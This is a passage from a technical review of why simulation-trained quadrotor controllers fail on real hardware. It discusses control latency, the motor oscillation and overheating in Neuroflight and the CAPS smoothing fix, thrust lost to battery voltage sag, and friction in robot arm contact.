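In a simulator with delay, the camera policy covered an average of 32 percent of the course before colliding when it had trained without delay, and 73 percent when it had trained with delay. Delay is a diagnosed cause here because adding it to the simulator caused the failures and adding it to the training prevented many of them. Yu and colleagues ran this test only in simulation. They also flew a real drone, but with other methods, so their results don't show how many of these failures would occur on hardware.

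The right amount of delay to simulate depends on where the network runs. In *E2E-Fly*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) measured about 90 ms when a ground computer ran the network and sent commands over a telemetry link, and under 30 ms when a computer on the drone ran it. They commanded the same sudden change in rotation rate on the real and simulated drones, then added delay to the simulation until the two responses lined up. In the simple braking loop above, reducing the delay from 90 to 30 ms triples the highest stable gain, from 17 to 52 per second.

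Sun and colleagues write that leaving the communication delay out of training often causes rapid oscillation or complete loss of control. They don't report how many flights failed this way, so the claim rests on their experience rather than on measurements. The policies they trained with the delay flew on the real drone without further tuning.

They also tested one task, racing among random obstacles, with hardware in the loop. In this kind of test, a real drone flies in an empty room while a computer generates the images it would see if the room had obstacles. The drone can hit a virtual obstacle without damage. Unlike a second simulator, this setup uses the real radio link and motors, so it includes their delays even if nobody has modeled them. Tracking the drone and generating the images also add some delay.

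Other groups also set the training delay from measurements. *Learning Visuomotor Quadrotor Flight Through Dynamic Narrow Gaps via Differentiable Simulation* (2026) uses a new delay between 30 and 40 ms for each simulated flight. *AgilePE* (2026), a study of drones that chase each other, fits one delay for thrust and another for rotation to recorded responses. Its motion model omits drag, so more effort went into the timing than into the missing forces that pushed the Bebop off course.

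### How much the inner controller protects

An inner controller can also protect against some errors unrelated to delay. In *Agile Fall Recovery for Quadrotors with Bidirectional Thrust via Reinforcement Learning*, Zhao, Zhong and colleagues (2026) trained a policy to get a fallen quadrotor off the ground and into a stable hover, even when it started upside down. The policy gives thrust-and-rate commands 50 times a second, and an inner controller turns them into motor speeds 200 times a second.

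This inner controller uses incremental nonlinear dynamic inversion. It estimates the turning moment M_est that the rotors are producing, compares the drone's measured angular acceleration α with the desired one, and asks for the moment

M_desired = M_est + K (α_desired − α)

where K is a gain. If a payload or a gust turns the drone the wrong way, α changes and the controller adds a correction.

In 5,000 simulated attempts per policy, the drone recovered 95 percent of the time with this arrangement, 89 percent with a simpler proportional inner controller, and 69 percent when the network commanded motor speeds directly. Zhao and colleagues flew only the first two versions.

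| Condition on the real drone | Successful recoveries, full inner controller | Successful recoveries, simpler inner controller |
|---|---|---|
| No disturbance | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Wind | 8 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Extra weight | 8 of 10 | 4 of 10 |

The simulator ranked the two designs correctly, but the difference in drift was much larger on the real drone. In simulation, the drone drifted 8 cm further on average with the simpler inner controller. In real recoveries, it drifted 59 cm further without a disturbance and 94 cm further with the extra weight.

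Ten trials per condition are too few to give precise success rates. The experiment also provides little evidence about latency itself, because Zhao and colleagues trained every version with a one-step delay between the drone's computer and its flight controller and never removed that delay.

### Removing the randomization of delay

Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Precise Aggressive Aerial Maneuvers with Sensorimotor Policies*, tested separately whether it helps to vary the delay during training. Their drone is 38 cm wide and 10 cm high and flies through a tilted slot measuring 60 by 20 cm, which leaves 5 cm above and below it. The network sees the slot through a camera and gives thrust-and-rate commands. In the simulator, the drone's response to these commands is

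response at step n = average of the w commands that end h steps earlier

where h is the delay and w determines how much the response smooths out sudden changes. Wu and colleagues fitted both to measurements from the real drone. During training, they varied the delay by 40 percent for thrust and 30 percent for rotation. They also multiplied the responses by random factors that lasted 0.5 to 1.5 seconds, and pushed the simulated drone with random forces for a third of a second at a time.

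They then trained policies that each lacked one of these three variations and flew them with hardware in the loop, using a real drone and an imaginary slot. Removing either the random response factors or the random forces significantly lowered the camera policy's success rate for slots tilted by 60 or 80 degrees. The drone drifted sideways into the long edges or lost height and hit the short ones. Removing the variation in delay made little difference.

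Wu and colleagues attribute this to the low latency of their thrust-and-rate interface, about 20 ms for rotation. A 30 percent error in that delay is 6 ms. At its maximum rotation rate of 6 radians per second, the drone turns 2 degrees in that time, which moves the propeller tips about 7 mm, well within the 5 cm clearance. In an unmodelled delay of 60 ms, it would turn 21 degrees if uncorrected and the tips would move nearly 7 cm, enough to hit the frame.

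The experiment doesn't contradict *FlightBench*, because Yu and colleagues removed the entire delay from training. Wu and colleagues kept the measured average and removed only the variation around it, which seems to matter much less when the delay is short and well measured.

Removing any of the three variations from training hardly affected a second policy, which received the drone's true velocity and the slot's position. The camera policy has to infer its speed from successive images, so an unexpected response can also make it misjudge how it is moving. When trained with all three variations, the camera policy passed through real slots in 29 of 30 attempts at tilts of up to 60 degrees and in 27 of 30 at steeper tilts.

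### When direct motor commands do work

Rotor-level commands can work on real hardware. The Delft racing drones flew with them, although the real Bebop lost most of its simulated lead in lap time. *HoLoArm* (2026) describes a quadrotor with flexible arms whose network sends commands straight to the electronics that drive the motors. The network runs on the flight controller, so its commands don't have to travel over a radio link or from a separate onboard computer. It also receives its own recent commands as input, which can help it allow for those that have not yet taken full effect. The real drone followed a figure of eight at two speeds.

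Slow tasks leave more time for late corrections. In *End-to-End Image-Goal Navigation for Agile Quadrotors via Recurrent State Distillation* (2026), a workstation receives video from a real drone and sends commands back by radio. The drone has to fly to where a given photograph was taken, on average 3 m away. It succeeded from 21 of 25 starting points, even though the video delay varied and 31 percent of the frames were lost.

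Moving the network onto the drone shortens the communication delay but does not reduce motor lag. *Autonomous Navigation at the Nano-Scale* (2026), a review of very small drones, gives a motor time constant of about 0.15 seconds, nearly four times the 0.04 seconds in *HoLoArm*. An inner controller can't avoid this lag because its commands pass through the same motors. The review describes a training method by Stroobants and colleagues in which the network learns to compensate for the lag by predicting the drone's response, which reduced tracking error and oscillation in real flight.

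## Smooth flight in simulation, oscillating and overheating motors in the air

The inner controllers that protected quadrotors from delay were conventional. A group at Boston University replaced the inner controller with a neural network. On the real drone, the network followed the pilot's commands almost as accurately as a conventional controller, but the motors drew nearly three times as much current and overheated. This group and the others in this section had validated their controllers only in simulation before flight.

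### A network inside the flight controller

*Neuroflight* (Koch, Mancuso and Bestavros, 2019) describes flight software for racing quadrotors. The pilot requests a rotation rate about each of the three axes. A neural network with two hidden layers of 32 units receives the difference between the requested and measured rates on each axis, along with the change in that difference since the last reading. It outputs a power level between 0 and 1 for each motor. The network runs on the drone's flight controller up to 2,000 times a second.

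The team trained in the Gazebo simulator, with the simulated drone pinned at its centre of mass so that it could rotate but not travel. The simulated drone was an Iris, which weighed 1,282 g and had 55 cm between opposite motors. The real drone, NF1, weighed 432 g, with 21 cm between opposite motors. Koch and colleagues adjusted only the simulated motors to resemble NF1's.

An earlier version of the reward depended only on the rotation error. It produced networks that behaved like a conventional controller with its gains set too high, correcting themselves without end. On hardware, this can destroy a motor. Rapidly changing commands make the drone's electronics send excessive current through the motor windings. The windings heat up, their insulation fails, and the bare wires short-circuit. The new reward therefore had three parts:

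r = −(e_roll² + e_pitch² + e_yaw²) + α(1 − ȳ) + β Σ max(0, c − (Δy_i)²)

Here each e is a rotation error, ȳ is the average motor command, Δy_i is the change in motor i's command since the last step, and α, β and c are constants. The last part rewards steady commands, but only while the drone is close to the requested rates, so it doesn't discourage a quick response to the pilot.

In simulation, networks trained this way changed their commands 88 percent less from step to step than those from the earlier setup. Koch and colleagues also added noise to the simulated gyroscope readings and saw less motor oscillation on the real drone. NF1 flew stably and performed rolls and flips, but with the motors idling it drew 0.67 A, compared with 0.60 A under the conventional controller.

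### A better simulator and a five-part reward

The next version modeled the aircraft much more closely. In *Flight Controller Synthesis via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Koch (2019) built a test stand around the drone's own electronics to measure how its motors respond, including the latency of their command signal. He also built a simulated copy of NF1 to replace the Iris.

The reward grew to five parts, which Mysore, Mabsout and colleagues (2020), in *How to Train your Quadrotor*, list with their weights:

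- a penalty of 100 times the largest change in any motor command since the last step
- a bonus of up to 1,000 for using little power while the rotation error is small
- a reward for reducing the rotation error
- a penalty of a billion times any amount by which a command exceeds full power
- a penalty of a billion for each motor that is off while the pilot requests a rotation

With these weights, exceeding full power by one ten-millionth loses 100 points, as much as swinging a motor from zero to full power in a single step. Mysore and colleagues argue that parts of the reward on such different scales interfere with each other, and that the tuning suited the simulator rather than the real drone. Only one of dozens of networks trained in simulation was controllable in flight.

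That network's average rotation error in flight was 5.19 degrees per second, close to the conventional controller's 5.01. But it drew 22.87 A on average, compared with the conventional controller's 8.07 A, and its motor commands oscillated strongly at about 330 Hz. At those currents, NF1's 1.5 Ah battery would last about 4 minutes instead of 11. The researchers had to limit their tests because the motors overheated.

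They write that the five-part reward consistently gave smooth control in simulation, but their measurements in a second study, *Regularizing Action Policies for Smooth Control with Reinforcement Learning* (Mysore, Mabsout and colleagues, 2020), suggest otherwise. It scores the roughness of a motor signal by multiplying the strength of each frequency in it by that frequency and averaging the results. The best Neuroflight network's signal was about 11 times as rough as the conventional controller's, both in simulation and in flight. The oscillation was therefore visible in the simulator, but the simulated results include no figure for current or temperature, so its effect on them became apparent only on the real drone.

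### Why accurate flight doesn't protect the motors

A drone's body barely responds to very fast changes in thrust. If an oscillation of frequency f gives the drone an angular acceleration that swings between +a and −a, then

swing in rotation rate = a / (2πf)
swing in angle = a / (2πf)²

With a = 5,000 degrees per second squared, an oscillation at 3 Hz swings the rotation rate by 265 degrees per second either way, and the drone wobbles wildly. At 330 Hz, the swing is only 2.4 degrees per second, less than half the network's average error in flight, and the angle changes by about a thousandth of a degree.

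Motor lag hides the oscillation further. When the command oscillates at 330 Hz, the speed of a rotor with a time constant of 0.03 seconds, one of the values for the Bebop, swings only about a sixtieth as much as the command. The electronics still send current through the windings to try to match the command. Heat in a winding grows with the square of the current, so a current that alternates between zero and twice its average produces twice as much heat as a steady current with the same average.

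A property such as "the rotation error never exceeds 30 degrees per second" can therefore hold while a motor is burning out. The property is violated only once the motor fails, perhaps minutes into the flight, whereas the race car's proof covered 7 seconds. Even a correct proof or statistical certificate for this property would not cover the motors. To cover them, engineers could add current and temperature to the plant model, or require that no command change by more than a fixed amount per step. The second option needs no new physics, because every simulator already contains the commands.

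### Where the oscillation starts

Training can produce an oscillating controller even in a perfect simulator. Mysore and colleagues built a toy problem with no noise or lag, in which a network receives the gap between a number and its target, and its output is added to the number. The best output equals the gap. Networks trained with standard algorithms instead behaved almost like a switch, producing a large output in one direction or the other, so the number kept jumping back and forth across the target.

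A network that reacts this sharply also amplifies sensor noise. Neuroflight's network receives the change in error since the last reading. At 2,000 readings a second, a random jump of 1 degree per second between readings looks like an angular acceleration of 2,000 degrees per second squared, and the network responds with a burst of motor power. If the simulator has little or no noise, training doesn't teach the network to ignore such jumps. Motor lag makes the problem worse because, like communication delay, it makes corrections arrive late.

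Vibration may add to the problem. NF1's motors can turn up to about 560 times a second, so an unbalanced propeller could shake the gyroscope at 330 Hz. Mysore and colleagues didn't test this, but they found that networks that issue commands much faster than the machine can respond tend to learn rougher control.

### Penalizing abrupt changes in command

Their remedy, called CAPS, adds two penalties to the training objective J:

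J_CAPS = J − λ_T ‖π(s_t) − π(s_(t+1))‖ − λ_S ‖π(s_t) − π(s̄)‖

Here π(s) is the network's command in state s, s_t and s_(t+1) are successive states, and s̄ is a state sampled randomly near s_t. The temporal penalty, weighted by λ_T, discourages sudden changes in the command from one step to the next. The spatial penalty, weighted by λ_S, discourages different commands in nearly identical states, so that a small measurement error can't change the command much. Both penalties act directly on the network, whereas a reward for smoothness affects it only through the training algorithm's estimate of future reward.

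Mysore and colleagues kept Neuroflight's network design and training algorithm but reduced the reward to tracking error and a minimum thrust. All ten networks they trained with both penalties could fly. The table gives average rotation errors in degrees per second and roughness scores multiplied by 1,000.

| Controller | Error, simulated | Error, real | Roughness, simulated | Roughness, real | Current, real |
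|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 11.41 | 5.01 | 0.29 | 0.40 | 8.07 A |
| Neuroflight | 7.30 | 5.19 | 3.23 | 4.30 | 22.87 A |
| Temporal penalty only | 11.36 | 7.82 | 0.056 | 1.10 | 7.59 A |
| Spatial penalty only | 16.66 | 14.85 | 0.021 | 0.37 | 4.59 A |
| Both penalties | 9.26 | 9.28 | 0.021 | 0.16 | 4.86 A |

With both penalties, the drone drew 79 percent less current than with Neuroflight, though its rotation error was almost twice as large. Some of the difference in current may come from differences in the pilot's commands.

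The networks trained with only the temporal penalty are a clearer case of smoothness failing to transfer. They were about five times as smooth as the conventional controller in simulation, but nearly three times as rough in flight. Mysore and colleagues had expected this penalty alone to be sensitive to differences between simulator and drone. The penalty covers only states that follow one another in simulation, while real noise also pushes the measurements into neighbouring states.

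*Gradient-based Regularization for Action Smoothness in Robotic Control with Reinforcement Learning* (2024) drops the spatial penalty, on the grounds that the temporal one had more influence in the CAPS experiments. The drone flights don't support this choice, because networks with only the temporal penalty were seven times as rough as those with both.

Filtering the commands after training changes how the machine responds to the network. In the toy problem, two common filters caused some overshoot and oscillation, and a third caused a complete loss of control.

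### A different reward in the same simulator

In *How to Train your Quadrotor*, Mysore and colleagues kept Koch's improved simulator and changed the reward instead. They scored tracking, thrust and smoothness from 0 to 1 and combined the scores as

r = (r_tracking × r_thrust × r_smoothness)^(1/3)

The researchers multiplied the scores instead of adding them, so one score near zero pulls the whole reward down, and excellent tracking can't make up for very poor smoothness. They also gave the network its own previous command as an input and trained it on more realistic pilot commands.

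Every network trained this way could fly the real drone. The average rotation error was 4.20 degrees per second and the average current 5.86 A, both lower than for the conventional controller. The main oscillation was much weaker, and its frequency fell from 330 to about 130 Hz. The researchers changed several things at once, so the flights don't show how much each change contributed, but they do show that the overheating could be avoided without a better simulator.

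That simulator was still inaccurate. When the team replayed motor commands recorded in flight, the simulated rotation rates had drifted about 3 degrees per second from the real ones after 3 milliseconds, and the gap kept growing. The researchers argue that this is accurate enough because the network issues a new command every 1.4 milliseconds and uses only the current and previous readings. That is doubtful, since a motor can take tens of milliseconds to respond, so each command affects the drone well beyond the next two steps. They have better support from a more direct comparison, in which the simulated and real drones received the same pilot commands and differed by 6.5 degrees per second on average.

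In preliminary tests, longer training seemed to make the motor commands noisier on the real drone. The researchers therefore stopped training early, even though the networks were still improving in simulation.

### Adding motor lag and noise to the simulator

Molchanov, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Sim-to-(Multi)-Real*, put the missing effects into the simulator. They trained networks to set the rotor thrusts of the Crazyflie, a palm-sized quadrotor weighing about 30 g, without a conventional inner controller. In their simulator, a commanded rotor speed u becomes a thrust f in three steps:

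u′(t) = u′(t−1) + (4Δt / T)(u(t) − u′(t−1))
ε(t) = (1 − θ) ε(t−1) + σ n(t)
f(t) = f_max (u′(t) + ε(t))²

The first equation models the same kind of motor lag as the Delft simulator, with Δt the time step and T the time the rotor needs to get within 2 percent of a new speed. For the Crazyflie, T is 0.15 seconds, which corresponds to a time constant of about 0.04 seconds. The second equation adds noise that lasts for several steps, because each step combines part of the old error with a new random number n(t). The simulator also adds noise to the estimated position, speed and orientation and to the gyroscope readings.

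A real drone flying a figure of eight was 19 cm off course on average when its network had been trained with all these effects. The average error was 21 cm with a network trained without motor lag, and the drone often overshot. It was 24 cm with a network trained without sensor and motor noise. The differences are small, and Molchanov and colleagues conclude that even networks trained without lag or noise work robustly on real drones.

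Their results don't rule out the kind of oscillation seen in Neuroflight. They measured oscillation in the drone's tilt, which they recorded 100 times a second, too slowly to reveal anything faster than 50 Hz. The paper reports neither motor commands nor current. The training also penalized large commands, and the researchers picked whichever of the two best networks in each group flew more smoothly in simulation.

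The team changed the drone itself by removing a software filter from the gyroscope signal and loosening a hardware filter. Filtering out noise delays the readings, so these changes shortened the delay and significantly reduced the drone's physical oscillation.

Before the real flights, the team also tested its networks in Gazebo with a more detailed rotor model. One network failed to take off there but hovered on the real Crazyflie with an average error of 14 cm, so a controller that fails in a second simulator can still work on hardware.

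### Which smoothness penalty works best

In *What Matters in Learning A Zero-Shot Sim-to-Real RL Policy…*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2024) compared seven ways of smoothing commands on a real Crazyflie. Their method, SimpleFlight, uses thrust-and-rate commands. The table gives the average distance from a figure-of-eight path, in centimetres, at three speeds.

| Smoothing method | Slow (0.6 m/s) | Normal (1.6 m/s) | Fast (2.5 m/s) |
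|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on commands | 3.5 | 7.7 | 31.0 |
| Low-pass filter | failed | failed | failed |
| Penalty on acceleration | 18.3 | 32.9 | failed |
| Penalty on jerk (rate of change of acceleration) | 2.4 | 4.7 | failed |
| Penalty on snap (rate of change of jerk) | 2.6 | failed | failed |
| Penalty on size of command | 4.4 | 6.6 | 11.0 |
| Penalty on change in command | 1.6 | 2.8 | 5.1 |

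Penalizing the change between successive commands worked best at every speed. Penalties on the drone's motion did worse, especially in fast flight. The low-pass filter failed at all three speeds, as the toy problem suggested it might.

The strength of the smoothness penalty also matters. Chen and colleagues gave smoothness 0.4 times the weight of the task. At 0.2, some of the fast flights failed, and weights above 0.4 made the drone too sluggish to follow the path closely. They also found that giving the network its previous command as an input slightly worsened tracking in simulation, although Mysore and colleagues had added this input to help keep their networks smooth.

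When the researchers deliberately set the simulated motor time constant 30 percent too high, the tracking error in real flight at normal speed rose only from 2.8 to 3.6 cm. The inner controller probably compensated for much of the mismatch, so this result may not apply to networks that command the motors directly. The study ranks smoothing methods by tracking error and doesn't measure current or motor temperature.

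### Motor commands that still differed in 2025

Hegre, Rehberg and colleagues (2025), in *A Neural Network Mode for PX4 on Embedded Flight Controllers*, returned to direct motor commands. Their network replaces the whole chain of controllers in PX4, a widely used open-source autopilot, from position down to the individual motors. It runs on the flight controller of a 1.2 kg quadrotor and computes each command in less than 0.1 milliseconds. The team still kept a smoothness penalty in the reward, which penalized large commands and differences from past ones.

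On a square course, the real drone's position and velocity largely matched the simulation, but its motor commands differed more. Hegre and colleagues attribute this to inaccurate motor time constants. Their simulator used the same value for rotors speeding up and slowing down, although the ETH Zurich group had noted in 2017 that real rotors speed up faster. They recommend measuring the motors and propellers on a test bench but haven't yet checked whether this removes the difference. They also don't report current or motor temperature, so it's unclear whether the mismatch put extra strain on the motors.

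## Thrust that falls as the battery drains

Measuring a quadrotor's motors on a test bench, as Hegre and colleagues recommend, gives a model that is accurate for one battery voltage. In flight, the voltage falls as the battery drains, which lowers the drone's maximum thrust. Sánchez Roncero, Andersson and Ögren (2026), in *Battery-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Aggressive Quadrotor Flight*, added a battery model to their training simulator and flew the resulting controllers with and without a voltage reading. They chose which controllers to fly based on simulation results, without a proof or a statistical certificate. At the highest speed, the real drone strayed further from its path than the simulator had predicted.

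### Slow discharge and sudden sag

A lithium-polymer cell supplies 4.2 V when full and about 3.2 V at the lowest healthy charge, according to *L1Quad* (2023). That decline takes minutes, but the voltage also drops within a fraction of a second whenever the motors draw more current, because a current I through the battery's internal resistance R lowers the output voltage by I × R. Most of this voltage returns when the load falls. Racing drones often draw more than 100 A, according to the survey *Autonomous Drone Racing* (2023). At 100 A, a resistance of 0.01 ohm would lower the voltage by 1 V.

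Sánchez Roncero and colleagues, at KTH in Stockholm, fitted both effects for the Crazyflie Brushless, a 38 g quadrotor:

V = 4.2 − 0.0007 q − 0.040 z₁ − 0.102 z₂ − 0.042 z₃ − (onset term)

Here q adds up the motor load over the whole flight, and z₁, z₂ and z₃ are averages of recent load that fade over 0.1, 0.02 and 6 seconds. The onset term briefly deepens the dip when the load jumps. On flights left out of the fit, the model's typical error was 32 millivolts.

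With these coefficients, a battery that reads 4.2 V at rest drops to about 3.96 V in hover and settles at about 3.58 V with all four motors at full power. Hovering lowers its voltage by roughly 0.07 V per minute. A few seconds at full power therefore lower the voltage about as much as six minutes of hovering.

### What the lost voltage costs in thrust

The electronics control each motor by switching the battery voltage on and off very quickly. The fraction of time it is on is the duty, u. Sánchez Roncero and colleagues found that the rotor settles at a speed, in radians per second, of

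Ω = 880 (uV)^0.802

If the voltage falls from 4.2 to 3.5 V at the same duty cycle, the rotor speed changes by a factor of (3.5 / 4.2)^0.802 = 0.864, a loss of about 14 percent. If thrust is proportional to the square of rotor speed, it changes by a factor of 0.864² = 0.746, a loss of about 25 percent.

*L1Quad* instead models thrust as proportional to the square of the voltage, which gives a loss of 31 percent. In *How to Model Your Crazyflie Brushless*, Gräfe, Scherer and colleagues (2026) measured the thrust of this drone's rotors and fitted a cubic curve. Their curve gives a loss of about 20 percent, from 1.09 to 0.88 N for the four rotors together.

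Gräfe and colleagues' simulator didn't model battery voltage, so full command always gave the same rotor speed. They varied thrust by up to 20 percent during training, which happens to cover a loss of this size. A network trained that way hovered 4 cm from its target on the real drone, while one trained without randomization was 28 cm off. The position errors from too little randomization were mainly vertical, and the researchers suspect that small inaccuracies in mass and thrust caused them. A draining battery would also cause vertical errors, but they didn't test for it.

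### Compensation, and where it stops

Most multicopters use open-loop motor electronics, which don't measure and correct rotor speed, so the same command produces less thrust as the battery drains (*Autonomous Flight through Cluttered Outdoor Environments Using a Memoryless Planner*, 2021). In *Accurate Control under Voltage Drop for Rotor Drones*, Liu, Jia and colleagues (2025) show a real eight-rotor drone slowly sinking for this reason under a conventional controller.

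The Crazyflie's firmware compensates. It works out the voltage v that a motor needs for the requested thrust and sets

u = v / V_c

where V_c is the measured battery voltage, smoothed over about 0.2 seconds. Since rotor speed depends only on the product uV, raising the duty as the voltage falls keeps the speed constant. By the fitted law, each motor needs about 1.9 V in hover, which is a duty of 48 percent at 3.96 V and 54 percent at 3.5 V.

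The smoothing delays the compensation when the voltage dips suddenly. A harder limit is that duty can't exceed 100 percent. Suppose that in a sharp turn one motor needs 3.8 V and the other three need 3.0 V. With the battery at 4.0 V, the duties are 95 and 75 percent. At 3.5 V, they would need to be 109 and 86 percent. The firmware then subtracts the excess 9 points from all four motors, leaving 100 and 77 percent. This roughly preserves the difference that turns the drone, but every rotor delivers less thrust than the controller commanded.

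A low cap on requested thrust makes shortfalls rarer. The firmware's default settings cap it at 0.732 N, about twice the drone's weight. According to the fitted law and the thrust curve, four equally loaded motors could deliver that much until the battery voltage falls to about 3.0 V. Sánchez Roncero and colleagues also tried a cap of 0.916 N, which the motors can deliver only above about 3.6 V. At full power, even a fresh battery's voltage drops slightly below 3.6 V.

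### Fifty circles and 27 races

The team compared three kinds of policy. Stock has the default cap, High has the raised one, and High-V has the raised cap plus one extra input, the battery voltage smoothed over 10 seconds. All three give thrust-and-rate commands and were trained in the simulator with the battery model, from starting voltages between 3.45 and 4.20 V, so the difference between High and High-V comes from the voltage input. Stock and High differ in two ways, because raising the cap also makes the inner controller's corrections 25 percent stronger.

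In the first test, the drone flew a circle of radius r = 1 m at a set speed v, which takes a thrust of at least

T = m √(g² + (v²/r)²)

This gives 0.57 N at 3.36 m/s, 0.67 N at 3.84 m/s and 0.73 N at 4.08 m/s, before drag and corrections. The team made 50 flights of 20 seconds, five or six for each policy and speed. In the second test, the drone raced through twelve virtual gates in an area of 4.8 by 4 m. The team flew six races of four laps and three of 20 laps with each kind of policy.

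| | Stock | High | High-V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circle at 3.36 m/s, error | about 4 cm | about 4 cm | about 4 cm |
| Circle at 3.84 m/s, error | 14.3 cm | 8.5 cm | 7.2 cm |
| 4-lap race | 21.30 s | 20.07 s | 19.26 s |
| 20-lap race | 106.22 s | 99.76 s | 95.24 s |
| Average lap after the first gate, 4-lap race | 5.33 s | 5.04 s | 4.81 s |
| Average lap after the first gate, 20-lap race | 5.31 s | 4.99 s | 4.76 s |

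All 27 races finished without a crash, and the paper mentions none in the circle flights. The battery cost performance, not safety.

Most of the improvement on the faster circle came from the higher cap, and the voltage reading removed another 15 percent of the error. The team flew only one trained network of each kind per task and speed, so some of that 15 percent could be due to luck in training. Simulations suggest that the effect is real. A policy that received a constant 3.95 V in place of the reading did about as well as High. High-V flew circles substantially worse when it received a recording from a nearly empty battery while its own battery was full. In racing, a wrong reading increased lap time by 1.84 percent on a low battery and by almost nothing on a full one.

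The slow part of the discharge did little harm in these races. The average lap was no slower over 20 laps than over four, and the simulator predicted average lap times to within about 0.1 seconds. On such a small course the drone spends much of its time braking for turns, so a longer track might give a different result.

### The speed at which the simulator was too optimistic

The circle at 4.08 m/s was a stress test. It requires 0.73 N of thrust before any drag or correction. Stock can't request more than that, so it should have come last. On the real drone, High-V was still the best, but High did worse than Stock. The errors were also larger than in simulation, even when the researchers compared the same stretch of flight.

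The battery model was probably not the cause. When the team replayed High's flights, the voltage and the share of requested force that the motors delivered were similar in simulation and on hardware. The total thrust requested was lower on the real drone, yet its motors saturated more often. The researchers list three possible causes, none of which they tested separately: errors in the position estimate, the inner controller's history, and moments that depend on the manoeuvre.

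A moment missing from the simulation would fit the pattern. The inner controller would have to run some rotors faster than others to oppose it, and those rotors would reach full duty first. This would matter mainly when the drone has little thrust to spare. By the fitted equations, the drone can sustain at most about 0.90 N of thrust on a fresh battery and 0.76 N on one that reads 3.7 V at rest. At 4.08 m/s, an error too small to notice on an easier circle could use up the remaining thrust.

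### Has sag brought down a learned controller?

There seems to be no published case of a simulation-trained controller that crashed or had to abort because of voltage sag. The Zurich group suspected battery voltage, among other things, when its policies strayed on the real drone, but the drone kept flying.

The closest report concerns a controller that never trained in a simulator. In *Low Level Control of a Quadrotor with Deep Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Lambert, Drew and colleagues (2019) learned a model of an older Crazyflie from about three minutes of flight data and used it to choose motor commands. They write that the drone becomes "uncontrollable" at low voltage under both their controller and the built-in conventional one. At more than 100 commands per second, its motion became clearly biased below 3.65 V. They don't report how many crashes occurred. Since the conventional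 controller failed too, the problem was the drone's weakened motors, not anything specific to learning. Adding the voltage to their model improved its predictions by less than 1 percent, apparently because the other inputs already reflected it.

SkyDreamer, the Delft system that turns gate outlines into motor commands, coped with a much larger loss of thrust. During a five-lap flight, an over-discharged battery cut the top rotor speed from 3,200 to 2,200 radians per second. If thrust is proportional to the square of rotor speed, the drone lost more than half of its maximum thrust. In training, the top speed had never been below 2,480 and had never changed during a simulated flight. Verraest and colleagues report that the system tracked the falling limit, altered its path and finished all five laps, more slowly than usual. It could do this because it receives the measured rotor speeds and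 has a memory. The KTH policies have neither, so a voltage reading gives them information they would otherwise lack.

Swift's simulator also included a battery model, though the policy received no voltage reading. The Delft competition networks received none either, and trained with the top rotor speed varied by 15 to 40 percent, depending on the network. Bahnam and colleagues list the narrowest range for the fastest network, so it was the least prepared for a weak battery.

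### Why a verified property can expire in flight

Suppose someone proves that a Crazyflie descending at 4 m/s always stops above the floor, using a model in which the rotors can produce 0.90 N. The drone weighs 0.37 N, so in the model it can brake at about 14 m/s² and stop in 57 cm. On the battery that reads 3.7 V at rest, maximum thrust is 0.76 N, so braking falls to about 10 m/s² and the drone needs 78 cm. Thrust drops by only 16 percent, but the stopping distance grows by 36 percent because the drone's weight is unchanged and the entire loss comes out of the thrust available for braking. A controller that starts braking 65 cm above the floor therefore stops in time on a full battery but hits the floor on the low one.

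The proof hasn't changed between the two descents, but the model that covered the drone at take-off no longer does. A proof without a time limit, like the one for the linear quadrotor controller, is especially easy to misread because its model assumes the battery never drains. Published thrust limits often hold only at the start of a flight. *Reaching the Limit in Autonomous Racing* (2023), for example, reports a maximum thrust of 12 times the drone's weight with a fully charged battery.

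Controllers trained for the fastest possible flight are the most vulnerable to this problem, because they rely on having full thrust. Origer and colleagues computed the fastest landing from a height of 5 m for the Bebop. With a top rotor speed of 12,000 rpm, the best plan starts braking 0.1 seconds later than with 10,000 rpm. In this calculation, a drone that follows the 12,000 rpm plan but can only reach 10,000 rpm always crashes, because it has already started braking too late by the time its rotors fall short of the expected speed.

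A wrong limit did less harm in the team's real flights. They capped the rotors at 11,000 rpm and gave a less aggressive network a limit that was 500 or 1,000 rpm too high. The drone left its intended path, mostly in the first lap, but kept flying. On a normal battery, the Bebop's limit fell by about 1 rpm per second over a six-minute flight, or 360 rpm in all. That is about half the 700 rpm error the network would have had at take-off with the nominal limit of 12,000 rpm, since the real limit was 11,300 rpm.

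Engineers can keep a property valid for the whole flight by proving it for the lowest thrust they will allow and landing before the battery can no longer supply it. This sacrifices the same performance that Stock gave up. They can also make voltage part of the model's state so the proof covers the discharge, but every added variable makes reachability analysis harder. For a statistical certificate, they would have to draw the starting voltage at random and include nearly empty batteries often enough to affect the result.

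A check for saturation also needs to use the rotor speeds the controller requests, because speeds that the motor model has already cut to what is possible would always pass. In *Battery-Aware Predictive Trajectory Planning and Control for Multirotors Under Disturbances*, a simulation study without a learned controller, Kidambi (2026) has the planner compare the requested speeds with two limits, a fixed one for the hardware and a lower one that depends on voltage. In the 150-second simulated mission, the battery limits made no difference at normal charge but changed the chosen path when the battery was low, so tests on a full battery alone would not have revealed their effect.

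## Robot arms and hands defeated by friction and contact

When a robot arm pushes an object, a small error in the modeled friction can determine whether the object moves at all. By contrast, a drone's thrust falls gradually as its battery drains, and a small error in the thrust model usually causes a small error in the motion. Researchers have tested many learned controllers for arms and hands on hardware, but beforehand they had validated them only in simulation, without a proof or a statistical certificate.

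### Why contact is hard to simulate

Two rigid objects either touch and press on each other, or they are apart and exert no force. *Contact Models in Robotics* (2023), a survey of robot simulators, lists this rule, the Signorini condition, among the basic laws of contact. Friction adds a second switch. In Coulomb's law, N is the force pressing two surfaces together, F is the friction force along the surface, and μ is the coefficient of friction:

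sticking: F ≤ μN
sliding: F = μN, directed against the motion

Suppose an arm pushes a 0.2 kg puck across a level table with a horizontal force of 0.93 N. The normal force on the puck is 1.96 N. If the simulator sets the coefficient of friction, μ, to 0.45, friction can resist at most 0.88 N, so the puck slides 12 cm in the first second. If the real value is 0.50, friction can resist up to 0.98 N and the puck doesn't move. An error of about a tenth in μ is enough to change the result from sliding to sticking. A controller with feedback can push harder if the puck doesn't move, but the puck may then break loose suddenly and overshoot.

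No single number describes real friction either. *Friction Variability in Planar Pushing Data* (2018) examines repeated pushes that followed noticeably different paths, although Coulomb's law predicts only one. The study attributes most of the variation to mechanical causes, such as friction that depends on the direction of sliding.

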